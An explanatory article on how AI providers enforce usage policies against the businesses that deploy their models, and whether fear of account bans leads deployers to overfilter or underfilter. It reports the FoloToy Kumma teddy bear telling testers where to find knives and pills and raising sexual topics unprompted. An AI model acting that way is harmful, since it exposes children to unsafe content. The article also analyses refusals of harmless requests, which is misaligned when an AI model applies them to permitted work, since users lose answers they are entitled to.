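# Provider enforcement and defensive overfiltering by AI deployers

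## How AI providers police the businesses built on their models

Many people use AI models through another company's product, such as a homework helper, a customer-service chat or a storytelling game. The *provider*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs the model and sells access to it. The *deployer* is the business or developer that builds the product, and the *end user* is the person who types into it. The deployer's software sends text to the model and receives answers through an API. To get access, deployers accept the provider's *usage policy*, its rules on what customers may do with the models. If a deployer or its end users break those rules, the provider can send a warning, limit access or end it.

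Providers police deployers to stop fraud, weapons work, child abuse and other misuse. But the fear of losing access to a model may also lead deployers to block requests that merely resemble violations, much as doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests their patients do not need. Whether deployers behave this way is hard to establish, because the direct evidence consists mostly of contracts, help pages and individual cases, and no one has measured how often it happens.

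### Where a block can happen

A student using a chemistry-homework app might ask why bleach gives off a toxic gas when it mixes with ammonia. The answer is ordinary household safety knowledge, but the question mentions two chemicals and a poison.

The deployer's own *filter* checks the question first. Some filters are little more than a list of forbidden words. Others call a *moderation endpoint*, a classifier that the provider runs and any deployer can query. OpenAI offers a free one that takes text or an image and returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm, violence and "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts. The deployer decides how to use the scores.

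If the question passes, the app sends it to the model, and the provider runs a second classifier on it, which the deployer can't control. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, and if a check fails, the end user sees no text. Finally, the model itself may refuse because it was trained to decline certain requests. The deployer has some influence over these refusals, since it can include instructions with every request telling the model to avoid a subject.

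The answer then passes back through the deployer's software, which can screen it again. OpenAI warns that a refusal or a careful safety answer can set off its moderation flag just because it discusses harmful content. The student might therefore lose a good explanation after the model has written it. All of these blocks can look much the same to the student.

The deployer's filter and the provider's classifier have different consequences for the deployer, though, because OpenAI's published warning sequence, described below, counts requests to the model. Those requests include questions that the provider's classifier stops, but not questions that the deployer's filter stops first, even if the filter sent them to the provider's moderation endpoint for a score.

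### What deployers answer for

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, apply to everyone who uses its services. Forbidden uses include weapons development, harassment, fraud, real-money gambling and "academic dishonesty". Some of these are loosely defined, so a homework app has to decide for itself when help with an essay becomes cheating. Breaking the rules or getting around the safeguards "may mean you lose access to our systems", and OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Customers can appeal.

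The previous version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The current version prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice without that involvement. The wording now refers explicitly to what makers of legal or medical apps do.

OpenAI used to vet applications before launch. According to the policy's changelog, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it dropped the requirement to register an application, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. A deployer today may therefore learn of an objection only after launch, when it could lose customers.

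Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers businesses on its API as well as "the end users of products or services integrating Claude", Anthropic's family of models. If Anthropic merely suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. Deployers must also disclose to users of a consumer chatbot that it is an AI. When a product gives an individual medical, legal or certain kinds of financial advice, a qualified person must review the advice before it goes out. General information, such as how a treatment works, does not need this review.

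The contracts make the deployer responsible for what its end users do. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, replaced in January 2026, held the customer "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account", including those of people using the customer's application. If an end user broke the terms, OpenAI could ask the deployer to suspend that person and could step in if the deployer was slow. If the deployer itself broke the terms, OpenAI could suspend its service, making reasonable efforts to give notice but acting without it where necessary.

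Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend a customer's access to part or all of the service if it reasonably believes that "any User" is breaking the usage policy. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension, including lost profits, so the provider loses only fees and goodwill if it suspends a deployer by mistake. The argument that deployers will be too careful starts from this division of losses.

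Laws may put similar pressure on providers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers laws that would make the original developers of models reduce the risks from other firms' modifications, and warns that such laws could encourage those developers to be overly restrictive. The paper's "downstream developers" are firms that modify a model, a narrower group than the deployers discussed here, many of whom use a model without modifying it.

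### OpenAI's warning sequence

OpenAI has published the steps by which a whole organisation can lose a model. OpenAI describes them in its developer guide as follows:

1. A classifier sorts each request to GPT-5, a model it launched in 2025, into risk thresholds.
2. If an organisation repeatedly hits high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If such requests continue past a stated period, "usually seven days", OpenAI stops the organisation's access to GPT-5.

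Suppose one user of the homework app spends a week trying to extract instructions for a nerve agent. The classifier scores those requests as high-risk, and OpenAI warns the deployer by email. If nothing changes, every student on the app loses access to GPT-5. This is an *organisation-level ban*, which cuts off the whole account regardless of which end user made the requests. Deployers can reduce this risk by sending a distinct code for each user, so that OpenAI can block one person instead.

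The sequence is limited in scope. The three steps refer to GPT-5, although *Safety checks*, another copy of OpenAI's guide, puts them under a heading that covers "GPT-5 and forward". OpenAI states that it may currently restrict individual users over "risky or suspicious biology or chemical activity", and that the criteria may change. It documents its cybersecurity safeguards separately. The published sequence does not show that a deployer would lose access to GPT-5 in a week over, for example, erotic fiction or unlicensed legal advice. OpenAI's general policy forbids some such uses, and OpenAI can act on them, but not necessarily on this timetable.

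OpenAI does not say what score counts as high, how many hits count as "repeatedly", or whether that number depends on an app's traffic, which makes it harder for a deployer to judge its risk. If one request in 100,000 trips the classifier, an app with 10,000 requests a day will average one hit every ten days, and an app with ten million will average a hundred a day. Under a fixed limit on hits, the larger app would be more likely to face enforcement because of its size, which a limit set as a share of traffic would avoid.

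OpenAI also does not mention a person confirming that a violation took place. As described, the sequence runs on the classifier's output, so a harmless question that scores high could push an organisation towards a warning just as a harmful one would. OpenAI does acknowledge that its checks make mistakes. In its help article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean it has found a violation, and asks anyone whose "clearly benign or authorized request is repeatedly blocked" to contact support. It is unclear whether support then removes those requests from the organisation's tally.

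Anthropic also counts violations by account. Its help article *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that API customers receive warnings linked to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account", but gives no equivalent of the seven-day period.

OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance to adjust, and among other steps recommends using the moderation endpoint to "detect and prevent problematic requests". OpenAI's technical documentation, however, advises developers to treat the endpoint's scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". This caution is sensible because the endpoint's categories are far broader than the usage policy's prohibitions. In OpenAI's worked example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. A deployer that blocked everything flagged would block war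 films, and would still lack a direct test for the biology and chemistry requests behind the published sequence, since none of the thirteen categories is specific to either science.

### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. Overturned bans came to about 10.6% of appeals and 0.37% of bans. The table adds the three preceding half-years, from the company's updates of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026. The percentages are calculated from its rounded totals.

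| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned as share of appeals | Overturned as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

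Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans rose about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people. It may also have reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of accounts. The figures may also cover different kinds of bans. In August 2025 Anthropic described them as enforcement of its usage policy, but from January 2026 it also listed its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country can lose an account without sending a harmful request.

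The larger problem is that Anthropic's ban figures do not separate deployers from consumers. The same total may include a person with a free chatbot account and a company with thousands of customers, so a deployer cannot work out its own chance of a ban from it. The figures also leave out warnings and temporary limits, which might change a deployer's behaviour just as much.

Overturned appeals don't measure the true error rate either, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly and every unappealed ban was correct, roughly 0.37% of bans were mistakes. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure would be nearer 10.6%. There is no evidence for either assumption. Spammers may not bother to appeal, which would favour the lower figure, but innocent users who can open an account with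 a competitor may not bother either. Reviewers can also uphold a bad ban or lift a good one, so the true rate could lie outside that range.

### False positives, overfiltering and defensive behaviour

A *false positive* is a harmless request that a classifier flags as a violation, or a rule-abiding account that a provider penalises. *Overfiltering* means blocking requests whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. A filter can produce many false positives without overfiltering.

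A small calculation shows why. Suppose a share *p* of the people who ask a certain question mean to do harm. An honest asker gains a benefit *b* from the answer, a malicious one causes harm *h*, and a block prevents both. Blocking the question is overfiltering when

(1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*.

If one asker in a thousand is malicious and the harm from answering them is 500 times the benefit *b* of answering an innocent asker, a block loses an average of 0.999*b* in benefit per asker and prevents 0.5*b* in harm, so it does more harm than good. If the harm is 5,000 times the benefit, the block prevents 5*b* in harm and is justified, even though 999 of every 1,000 people it stops are innocent. The bleach question probably belongs with the first case, because the answer is on the bottle and helps people avoid an accident, while detailed instructions for a nerve agent belong with the second.

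*Defensive behaviour* means taking a precaution to avoid a penalty rather than to benefit the patient or the user. In practice, motives are usually mixed. *Defensive Medicine*, a case report and review, prefers a definition from the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, under which doctors act defensively when they act "primarily (but not solely)" out of concern about malpractice liability. This definition can include a doctor who worries about both a lawsuit and the patient.

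The medical literature divides defensive behaviour into *assurance* and *avoidance*. Assurance means adding steps, such as ordering a scan that the symptoms do not call for. An AI deployer does this when it puts a second filter in front of the provider's classifier for fear of a warning. Avoidance means withdrawing a service, as when a surgeon turns away a high-risk patient. A health app would do this if it banned every question about medication to protect its account, although Anthropic's policy lets it explain how a drug works.

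*The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians*, a scoping review, describes assurance as usually harmless to patients and avoidance as harmful. This understates the harm of assurance even in medicine, since the review's own examples include unnecessary invasive procedures. It applies even less well to filters, because an extra filter can deny a user an answer, while an extra blood test seldom denies a patient treatment. If one filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests and a second, independent one stops 2%, together they stop 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%.

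Defensive behaviour can also occur without overfiltering, and vice versa. If the homework app refuses to discuss nerve-agent synthesis only because its owner fears an email from OpenAI, the refusal is defensive but still benefits the public. If the owner blocks the bleach question because they sincerely but mistakenly believe the answer is dangerous, they are overfiltering, but not out of fear of the provider.

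## The case that fear of losing access makes deployers block too much

Suppose the homework app has 5,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month. Answering one borderline question about toxic gases pleases one student, who would probably have kept paying anyway, but if that question helps trigger a ban, the app could lose $50,000 a month. Its owner doesn't know which requests the provider's classifier will score as dangerous, so the easiest protection is to block everything that looks similar. A later section covers when this calculation favours blocking.

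A student can do little when the app refuses a harmless question. The student probably can't tell what caused the refusal, and cancelling the subscription costs the app only $10 a month. Experience with social media suggests that suing wouldn't help either. *Who Do You Sue?*, an essay on platforms' power over speech, reports that US courts have consistently rejected claims from people whose posts a platform took down. The deployer therefore has much more to fear from the provider than from the users it wrongly refuses.

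### Where the argument comes from

Legal scholars developed this reasoning for bookshops, internet service providers and other *intermediaries*, businesses that carry other people's speech. *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) discusses an early example, the US Supreme Court's 1959 decision in *Smith v. California*. The court struck down a local law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the books' contents. It reasoned that under such a law booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to many legal books.

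Michael Meyerson, a law professor, coined the term *collateral censorship* in 1995, defining it as "the silencing by a private party of the communication of others". Meyerson explained why a distributor gives in sooner than an author. Authors may accept some legal risk because they believe in what they wrote or take pride in it, while a distributor has no such attachment to a stranger's words.

*Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) describes collateral censorship as the state threatening to punish company A unless it blocks speaker B. Company A will block more than it has to, because losing a few of its many users hardly matters, while repeated penalties could ruin it. Balkin exempts newspapers and book publishers, which have their own interest in defending what they print. Some deployers resemble publishers. A storytelling game sells the stories themselves, so its owner has a reason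 to defend a dark plot, whereas an airline gains nothing from letting its customer-service bot discuss poisons. Even so, the owners of one storytelling game, AI Dungeon, filtered players' stories in 2021 under pressure from OpenAI.

A provider's ban fits Meyerson's definition, which does not mention the state, but not Balkin's, because the provider is a private company. The difference matters for constitutional law, but a deployer that fears losing revenue has much the same incentive to block too much whether the threat comes from a government or a company.

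*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) comes closest to the deployer's situation because it examines chains of suppliers, such as a website that depends on a hosting company, which depends on a larger network. Kreimer argues that when a supplier near the top adopts a cautious policy, everyone below will censor themselves to keep their access if that costs less than finding a more permissive supplier. This implies that fear of losing access should cause less filtering among deployers who can easily switch to another provider's model.

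Kreimer also argues that intermediaries have a "peculiarly fragile commitment" to the speech they carry. One more customer brings in little money, and dropping that customer is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. Even when the expected penalty is no larger than the expected revenue, a risk-averse company may drop the customer as insurance.

In Wu's narrower version of the claim, the particular harm of collateral censorship is that the intermediary suppresses *more* than the speaker would have under the same penalty. Any penalty for speech will silence some people, including original speakers, so silence alone does not prove that an intermediary is being too careful. Wu expects intermediaries to suppress more because they get less of the benefit from the speech and run more risk, since they know less about the facts and have to judge a great deal of material quickly.

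The size of this gap depends on how the intermediary earns its money. Wu contrasts a site funded by advertising, which can delete a few posts without losing revenue, with an auction site, which loses income on each listing it blocks. Similarly, a deployer that charges for each answer loses income whenever it refuses. A deployer that charges a flat monthly fee does not, and it saves the provider's charge for an answer when its own filter stops the question. Some blocking that looks like fear of a ban could therefore be an effort to save money.

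Defenders of intermediary liability reply that customers will leave if an intermediary blocks too much, or that intermediaries can charge risky users more instead of dropping them. Kreimer accepts that a service provider that blocked all pornography might lose customers, but doubts that one that quietly blocked a third of it would. Many people also use a service that someone else, such as an employer or a college, chose for them, as a student does when a school buys the homework app. Intermediaries that charged risky users more would have to set prices by a group's average risk, so careful users would pay for the conduct of reckless ones.

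More recent writers have applied the argument to AI, but mainly to the risk of lawsuits. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article for the US free-speech group FIRE, notes that an AI developer, unlike a newspaper, cannot check every sentence before it is published. Tone argues that developers who fear lawsuits would need blunt tools and might block whole subjects. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that a California law will lead chatbots to give out a crisis-line number at any hint of distress, or to end the conversation. It draws on an article by Jess Miers and Ray Yeh to argue that such replies can deepen a person's shame and hopelessness. These predictions about legal liability are plausible, but neither article measures how AI companies responded to it or discusses bans by providers.

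### Takedown notices and blocked websites

The best evidence of excessive caution comes from researchers who tested internet companies with flawed complaints. Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, examined the effect of rules the Indian government had issued that April. To keep its legal protection, a company had to disable unlawful material within 36 hours of learning about it. Dara sent flawed takedown notices, on various grounds, to seven prominent hosts and search services. One notice asked a search engine to remove three links from its results for "online gambling". Six of the seven companies "over-complied", suppressing legitimate material. The rules did not require companies to tell the people who had posted the material, and gave those people no way to have it restored.

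Dara attributes the companies' response to the legal threat partly to uncertainty about what the law required. But all seven were subject to the same rules, so there was no comparison group that could safely ignore a complaint. Dara also concludes that companies with legal staff concentrated on commercially important material, which suggests they were saving money as well as avoiding liability. Separating these motives would require similar companies to handle the same complaints under different incentives, as participants did in Fiala and Husovec's laboratory experiment, described in a later section.

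A Dutch test produced a similar result. According to Kreimer, seven of ten internet service providers quickly obeyed a baseless demand to remove material. Neither test could separate the motives, and both samples are too small to give a general rate of wrongful removal.

Copyright complaints are far more common. Under US law, a host that removes material after a complaint can keep its *safe harbour*, a protection against damages for its users' infringements. No court has to decide first whether the user did anything wrong. R Street, a US think tank, argues that an accusation alone is enough to make hosts act, because they could otherwise face an expensive lawsuit.

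*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports three studies of this system. The first used surveys and interviews with more than three dozen respondents to learn how it worked, and the other two examined takedown requests. One sample contained about 1,800 requests, drawn from 108 million that Google Search received over six months in 2013 (Karaganis and Urban, 2015, *The rise of the robo notice*). Roughly 30% of the requests were questionable, and about one in 25 targeted a page that did not match the work the sender said it had copied. Both automated systems and people made mistakes.

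These percentages describe complaints, and a host can reject a bad complaint. An earlier count by Urban and Laura Quilter is more relevant to overblocking, because it covered complaints that had led a service provider or search engine to block something. Kreimer reports that 30% of those complaints involved weak or baseless claims. Some of the blocked material may still have infringed copyright, since a badly argued complaint can be about a real infringement.

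Neither count shows why the companies complied. A host that receives thousands of automated complaints may obey them all because it fears a lawsuit, or because reading them would take too many employees. Karaganis and Urban write that services can base their decisions on both a review of the material and their tolerance for risk. Urban and colleagues found that a few larger services had abandoned takedown notices in favour of methods such as content filtering. A deployer that screens requests before they reach the model also acts before anyone complains.

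Pennsylvania told internet service providers to block about 400 web addresses that state officials said contained child pornography. The providers complied in all but one instance without waiting for a court to rule, and the state's attorney general issued a press release effectively accusing the company that refused of aiding paedophiles. A federal court later found that, in complying, the providers had also blocked about 1.2 million innocent websites, or roughly 3,000 for each address on the list.

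Kreimer argues that intermediaries choose the cheapest way to block, and it is often cheaper to cut off a group of sites than a single page. Although the threat explains why the companies blocked anything, the cost of precision helps explain why they blocked so much. Similarly, the homework app's owner might add a filter for fear of a warning and, short of time, use a list of forbidden words that also catches the question about bleach.

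### Banks and payment companies

Banks have dropped whole groups of customers under money-laundering rules, a practice known as *de-risking*. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion over failures that included weak money-laundering controls. The next year Barclays tightened its criteria for the whole money-transfer sector and moved to close the accounts of many such firms in Britain. One was Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad relied on to send money to their families. These families stood to lose a legal and badly needed service because of the risks Barclays saw in that type of business. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction that kept its account open.

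In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers attracted heavier regulatory oversight. This is stronger evidence of motive than a count of closed accounts, although it relies on the banks' own explanations. The US Treasury, however, concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in de-risking.

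The two findings are compatible, because regulation affects profits. A bank has to watch a money-transfer firm's payments closely, and if the firm's fees don't cover the cost, the bank might close the account even if it didn't fear a fine. A deployer could face a similar choice if it had to review every flagged chemistry question by hand.

Payment companies police their customers by contract, as AI providers do. Kreimer notes that in 2004 PayPal planned to fine users up to $500 for breaking its rules on gambling, adult content and prescription drugs. People who want to suppress material can exploit a company's dependence on its suppliers. EFF, a digital-rights group, explains that if the company refuses to remove the material, they can go to those suppliers instead.

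In July 2025, itch.io, an online shop for independent games, hid all its adult works from search and browsing while it reviewed them. It said it had to act urgently to protect its ability to take payments. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had objected to *No Mercy*, a game featuring rape and incest, and urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold such games. Itch.io had already removed *No Mercy* when it hid the other works.

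The hidden works included many legal games and comics unrelated to the campaign. About a week later, itch.io began to restore the free ones. These involved no sales for a payment company to process, so the payment problem had not required hiding them. Cost-cutting is a poor explanation for hiding everything, since itch.io earns money from sales, though hiding every page was quicker than reviewing each one.

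It is less clear who made the threat. According to itch.io, the payment company Stripe said it could not support sexually explicit content because of its banking partners' restrictions. Mastercard denied requiring restrictions on game shops. If Stripe's account is right, the banks' caution passed through Stripe to itch.io and then to the games' creators, which is the kind of cascade Kreimer described.

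Civitai, a site for sharing and using image-generating AI models, came under similar pressure in 2025. It tightened its content rules that spring but refused to remove adult material altogether, and in May its card processor stopped serving it. Days later Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, including images with no sexual content. It cited both the demands of prospective payment partners and new laws, so the effect of the payment pressure is impossible to isolate. The case also only partly supports the argument about fear, because Civitai kept its adult material even though that meant losing card payments.

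### Legal penalties, contracts and real violations

The main objection to these comparisons is that they mix different kinds of penalty. The Indian companies, the American service providers and the banks feared legal penalties, while itch.io and Civitai feared losing a contract. Deployers also risk losing a contract, in their case with the AI provider, and this could make them either more or less cautious than the companies that feared legal penalties.

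Unlike a government official, a provider loses fees when its customers turn away harmless requests, so it has a reason to reassure them. A deployer may also be able to switch to another model, while a shop that loses the major card networks has few alternatives. But a deployer cannot insist on a court order, as the Pennsylvania company that held out could, because its provider can suspend it without one.

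Wu's theory also has a limit that matters for contracts. Wu argues that when a penalty targets the intermediary's own conduct, no one can assume that it will make the intermediary too cautious. An internet service provider that promises to scan a customer's email for viruses should be held responsible for breaking that promise, even though someone else sent the virus. Similarly, when Anthropic requires a deployer to disclose that its chatbot is an AI, the duty belongs to the deployer alone, and enforcing it gives the deployer no obvious reason to refuse harmless questions.

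A deployer's agreement to the usage policy does not bring every provider ban under this exception. Wu looks at the substance of a claim rather than its label, and would treat a claim that a forum negligently failed to remove a post as a claim about the post itself. By the same reasoning, a ban over a student's questions about nerve agents punishes the deployer for what the student typed, even if the contract calls it something else. The theory of collateral censorship fits that ban much better than it fits a penalty for failing to disclose the use of AI.

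Another objection is that some of the removed material did break the rules. Most of the copyright complaints Urban and colleagues examined had no obvious flaw, and some Civitai users had made sexual images of real people without their consent. Removing such material is not overblocking, even if the company acted out of fear.

Legal material can also break a contract. If a payment company bans all sexually explicit games, a shop that removes them is following the rule, even if the games are harmless. The shop goes further than the rule only when it also removes works that the payment company would have accepted, as itch.io did when it hid free games. Similarly, an AI deployer that blocks a harmless use may be complying with a provider policy that is too broad. To show that fear of enforcement made the deployer block too much, one would need to find harmless requests that the policy allowed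 and that the deployer would have answered if it had not feared a penalty.

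## The case that deployers still filter too little

A homework app can refuse occasional questions about bleach without losing many subscribers, but it risks losing more if it refuses to write essays. OpenAI's policy forbids academic dishonesty, yet some students want help cheating and can pay a less strict rival for it. The app's owner sees those cancellations every month, while the provider may never notice the essays. Deployers in this position may *underfilter*, meaning they answer requests whose expected harm exceeds their expected benefit.

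### Customers who want what the policy forbids

The argument that fear of enforcement makes deployers overfilter depends on a borderline answer earning them almost nothing. That is true of the bleach question, which has little to do with why students subscribe, but not when customers are paying for the forbidden use itself, such as essays for students who cheat or unlicensed legal advice. Civitai, for example, gave up card payments rather than remove its adult material.

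A deployer can also respond to a rule by changing how it describes its product. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, observe that many AI legal services call their products "legal information" or "self-help", even though they work as advice. The companies do this to limit their legal liability, but the same label could make a product look acceptable to an AI provider. Anthropic, for example, exempts general information from its professional-review rule.

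Competition doesn't always reward permissiveness, because the person who pays may want a strict product. The toymaker Curio, for example, tells parents in its app that its toys avoid adult themes, violence and politics. But parents can't easily check such a promise, and a toy may fail only after a long conversation that no adult hears.

### When a penalty can't exceed what the firm is worth

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the *judgment-proof problem*, in which a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause ignores the part it can't pay for. Suppose a start-up worth $100,000 has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so a filter that removed the danger for $20,000 a year would be worth buying. But the owners can lose only the $100,000 the firm is worth, so their expected loss is $1,000 a year. If money is all they care about,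 they won't pay more than that for the filter.

Amir and colleagues apply Shavell's reasoning to AI legal services because young companies with little money can serve thousands of people at low cost. One systematic error could harm many users, and the company's assets might cover very little of the damage.

Unlike a lawsuit, a provider's ban can penalize a deployer that has no money, because it doesn't require the deployer to pay anything. But a ban can't cost the owners more than the future value of the business, however much harm the product did, and they keep whatever money the firm has already made.

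The limit is lower still if the deployer can get back online. A small rival to the homework app might have 300 subscribers paying $10 a month. If a ban takes it offline for three days while it connects to another provider's model, it loses about $300 of revenue, plus the cost of the work, provided its subscribers stay. If the provider catches only one in ten such apps, the expected revenue loss is $30. The owner could easily earn more than that by ignoring the policy.

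Signing up with a provider takes little effort. For a March 2026 report, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tried signing up with five companies. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots imitating an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. However, the testers were new customers, and a provider might recognise a banned customer by its payment details.

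The judgment-proof problem concerns the gap between the penalty and the harm to other people, and a small firm can still fear the penalty despite that gap. An owner whose whole income comes from one app may dread a ban, and will probably take precautions that cost almost nothing, such as a list of forbidden words. The owner may skip testing how the app behaves over hour-long conversations, which costs far more. The firm would then filter both too much and too little, because the word list would stop the student's question about bleach, while someone seeking dangerous instructions could rephrase the request and get through.

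### The cost of checking

A firm that expects to pay for little of the harm it causes has little reason to budget for checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a related argument about verification. Having AI do a task gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but verifying the result gets cheaper much more slowly because it depends on scarce human time. More tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

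A company that skips the checks saves money, while other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues conclude that deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational", and that reckless companies can outcompete careful ones unless the law makes companies pay for rare disasters. The homework app, for example, could not afford to have a person check every answer.

An automated filter is the obvious substitute, but Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems can share blind spots. A deployer that screens a model with its provider's own moderation endpoint may run this risk.

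The argument fits chatbots less well than the autonomous agents for which Catalini and colleagues developed it. They point out that people can verify a chat reply in seconds, which helps explain why companies adopted chatbots early. Such checking protects a user who wants a safe and accurate answer, but it does not prevent a student from getting a forbidden essay, since the student will check only that the essay is good. The argument is also theoretical and does not establish how much deployers spend on filters.

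### Custom GPTs that broke the rules

Some of the earliest evidence of weak filtering comes from *custom GPTs*, chatbots that people configure in ChatGPT and can share through OpenAI's GPT Store. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) describes automated tests of 1,000 of them, chosen to cover a wide range of uses. One, Slot Machine Scout, offered gambling-related services, which the researchers classed as a severe violation of OpenAI's policy. They also counted Anti-Communist GPT as a violation because of its political subject.

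These examples prove that forbidden chatbots reached the store, but not that each did more harm than good. A chatbot about communism may hurt no one, so a policy violation isn't necessarily a case of underfiltering.

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) surveyed 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, the add-ons that connect a GPT to outside services. Several Actions collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits, and only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what data they collected. These findings are better evidence of weak enforcement than of weak filtering, because the developers were breaking the rules and a filter on users' questions would not have stopped them.

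In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) automated checks of whether custom GPTs comply with policy. Automation suits a marketplace with more chatbots than people could test by hand. But a compliance audit checks for answers that break the rules, so even a perfect score would not show how many harmless questions a chatbot refuses.

The makers of custom GPTs also differ from deployers who fear losing revenue. A hobbyist who earns nothing from a chatbot has little to lose if OpenAI removes it, so what happens in the GPT Store is weak evidence of how a company with thousands of paying customers would behave.

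### FoloToy's teddy bear

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a PIRG report published in November 2025, Murray, Cross and colleagues bought four AI toys but fully tested only three, because the fourth couldn't stay connected to the internet. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. Some exchanges were short, and others lasted between ten minutes and an hour.

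Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, had the weakest safeguards. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, its default model, the bear told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. In longer conversations it described sexual fetishes in detail and raised sexual subjects that the testers had not mentioned. It gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match only after the testers switched it to a model from Mistral, where OpenAI's classifiers could not have stopped the answer.

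The other two toys, Curio's Grok and the robot Miko 3, usually changed the subject or suggested asking an adult. Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so Grok probably used an OpenAI model too. If it did, two toymakers under the same usage policy filtered very differently, and the threat of enforcement was not enough to make FoloToy careful.

The testers brought up "kink" themselves, and the toys' answers varied between attempts. The results show what Kumma could tell a child, but they don't measure how often a child would hear it.

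Within days of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations, but the suspension became public only after an outside group bought the bear and published its conversations. OpenAI's published warning sequence covers high-risk requests to GPT-5, so it would not necessarily have caught a toy that used GPT-4o to talk about sex.

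#### What FoloToy changed

Futurism reported that FoloToy first planned to withdraw only its Kumma bear, then stopped selling all its toys and announced a company-wide safety audit. The pause was short, and Malay Mail (2025) reported that the bear was back on sale by 28 November.

FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* lists stronger rules on age-appropriate content, tighter limits on topics and new safeguards that run on the company's servers, where customers can't alter them. The company also changed Kumma's model, at least for a time. AFP reported that, according to the company's website, Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

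It is doubtful that FoloToy ever regained access to OpenAI's models. In November, Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the choices in FoloToy's customer portal and inferred that the suspension was over. But OpenAI told PIRG for the group's March 2026 report that FoloToy's access was still revoked, even though FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have opened an account under another name or may be advertising a model it doesn't have. No public evidence settles the question.

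When PIRG tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy quotes PIRG as calling it "better behaved". Kumma improved without any confirmed return to OpenAI.

No one can say how much of the improvement came from OpenAI's penalty, because FoloToy changed its filters and its model at about the same time and had just received terrible publicity in the weeks before Christmas. The company might have feared losing parents' trust more than losing one supplier, especially since it says its toys do not rely on any single provider by default. A ban should frighten such a company less than one with no other provider, according to Kreimer's argument about supply chains.

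The second test does not rule out overfiltering either. The reported results concern harmful answers the bear had stopped giving. The tighter limits on topics could now make the bear refuse to tell a child why fire is hot, and it would still count as better behaved.

#### Other toymakers

Any effect of OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy on other toymakers was not immediate. About a month later, PIRG published tests of Alilo's talking bunny, which was sold for children aged three and up and advertised as running on a smaller version of GPT-4o. Futurism reported that the bunny defined "kink" when asked and introduced new sexual subjects unprompted. Alilo may not have had time to react to the suspension. In January, Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that rates media for families, judged 27% of the outputs in its tests of AI toys inappropriate for children. That figure depends on what the testers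 asked, so it isn't the share of inappropriate replies in ordinary play.

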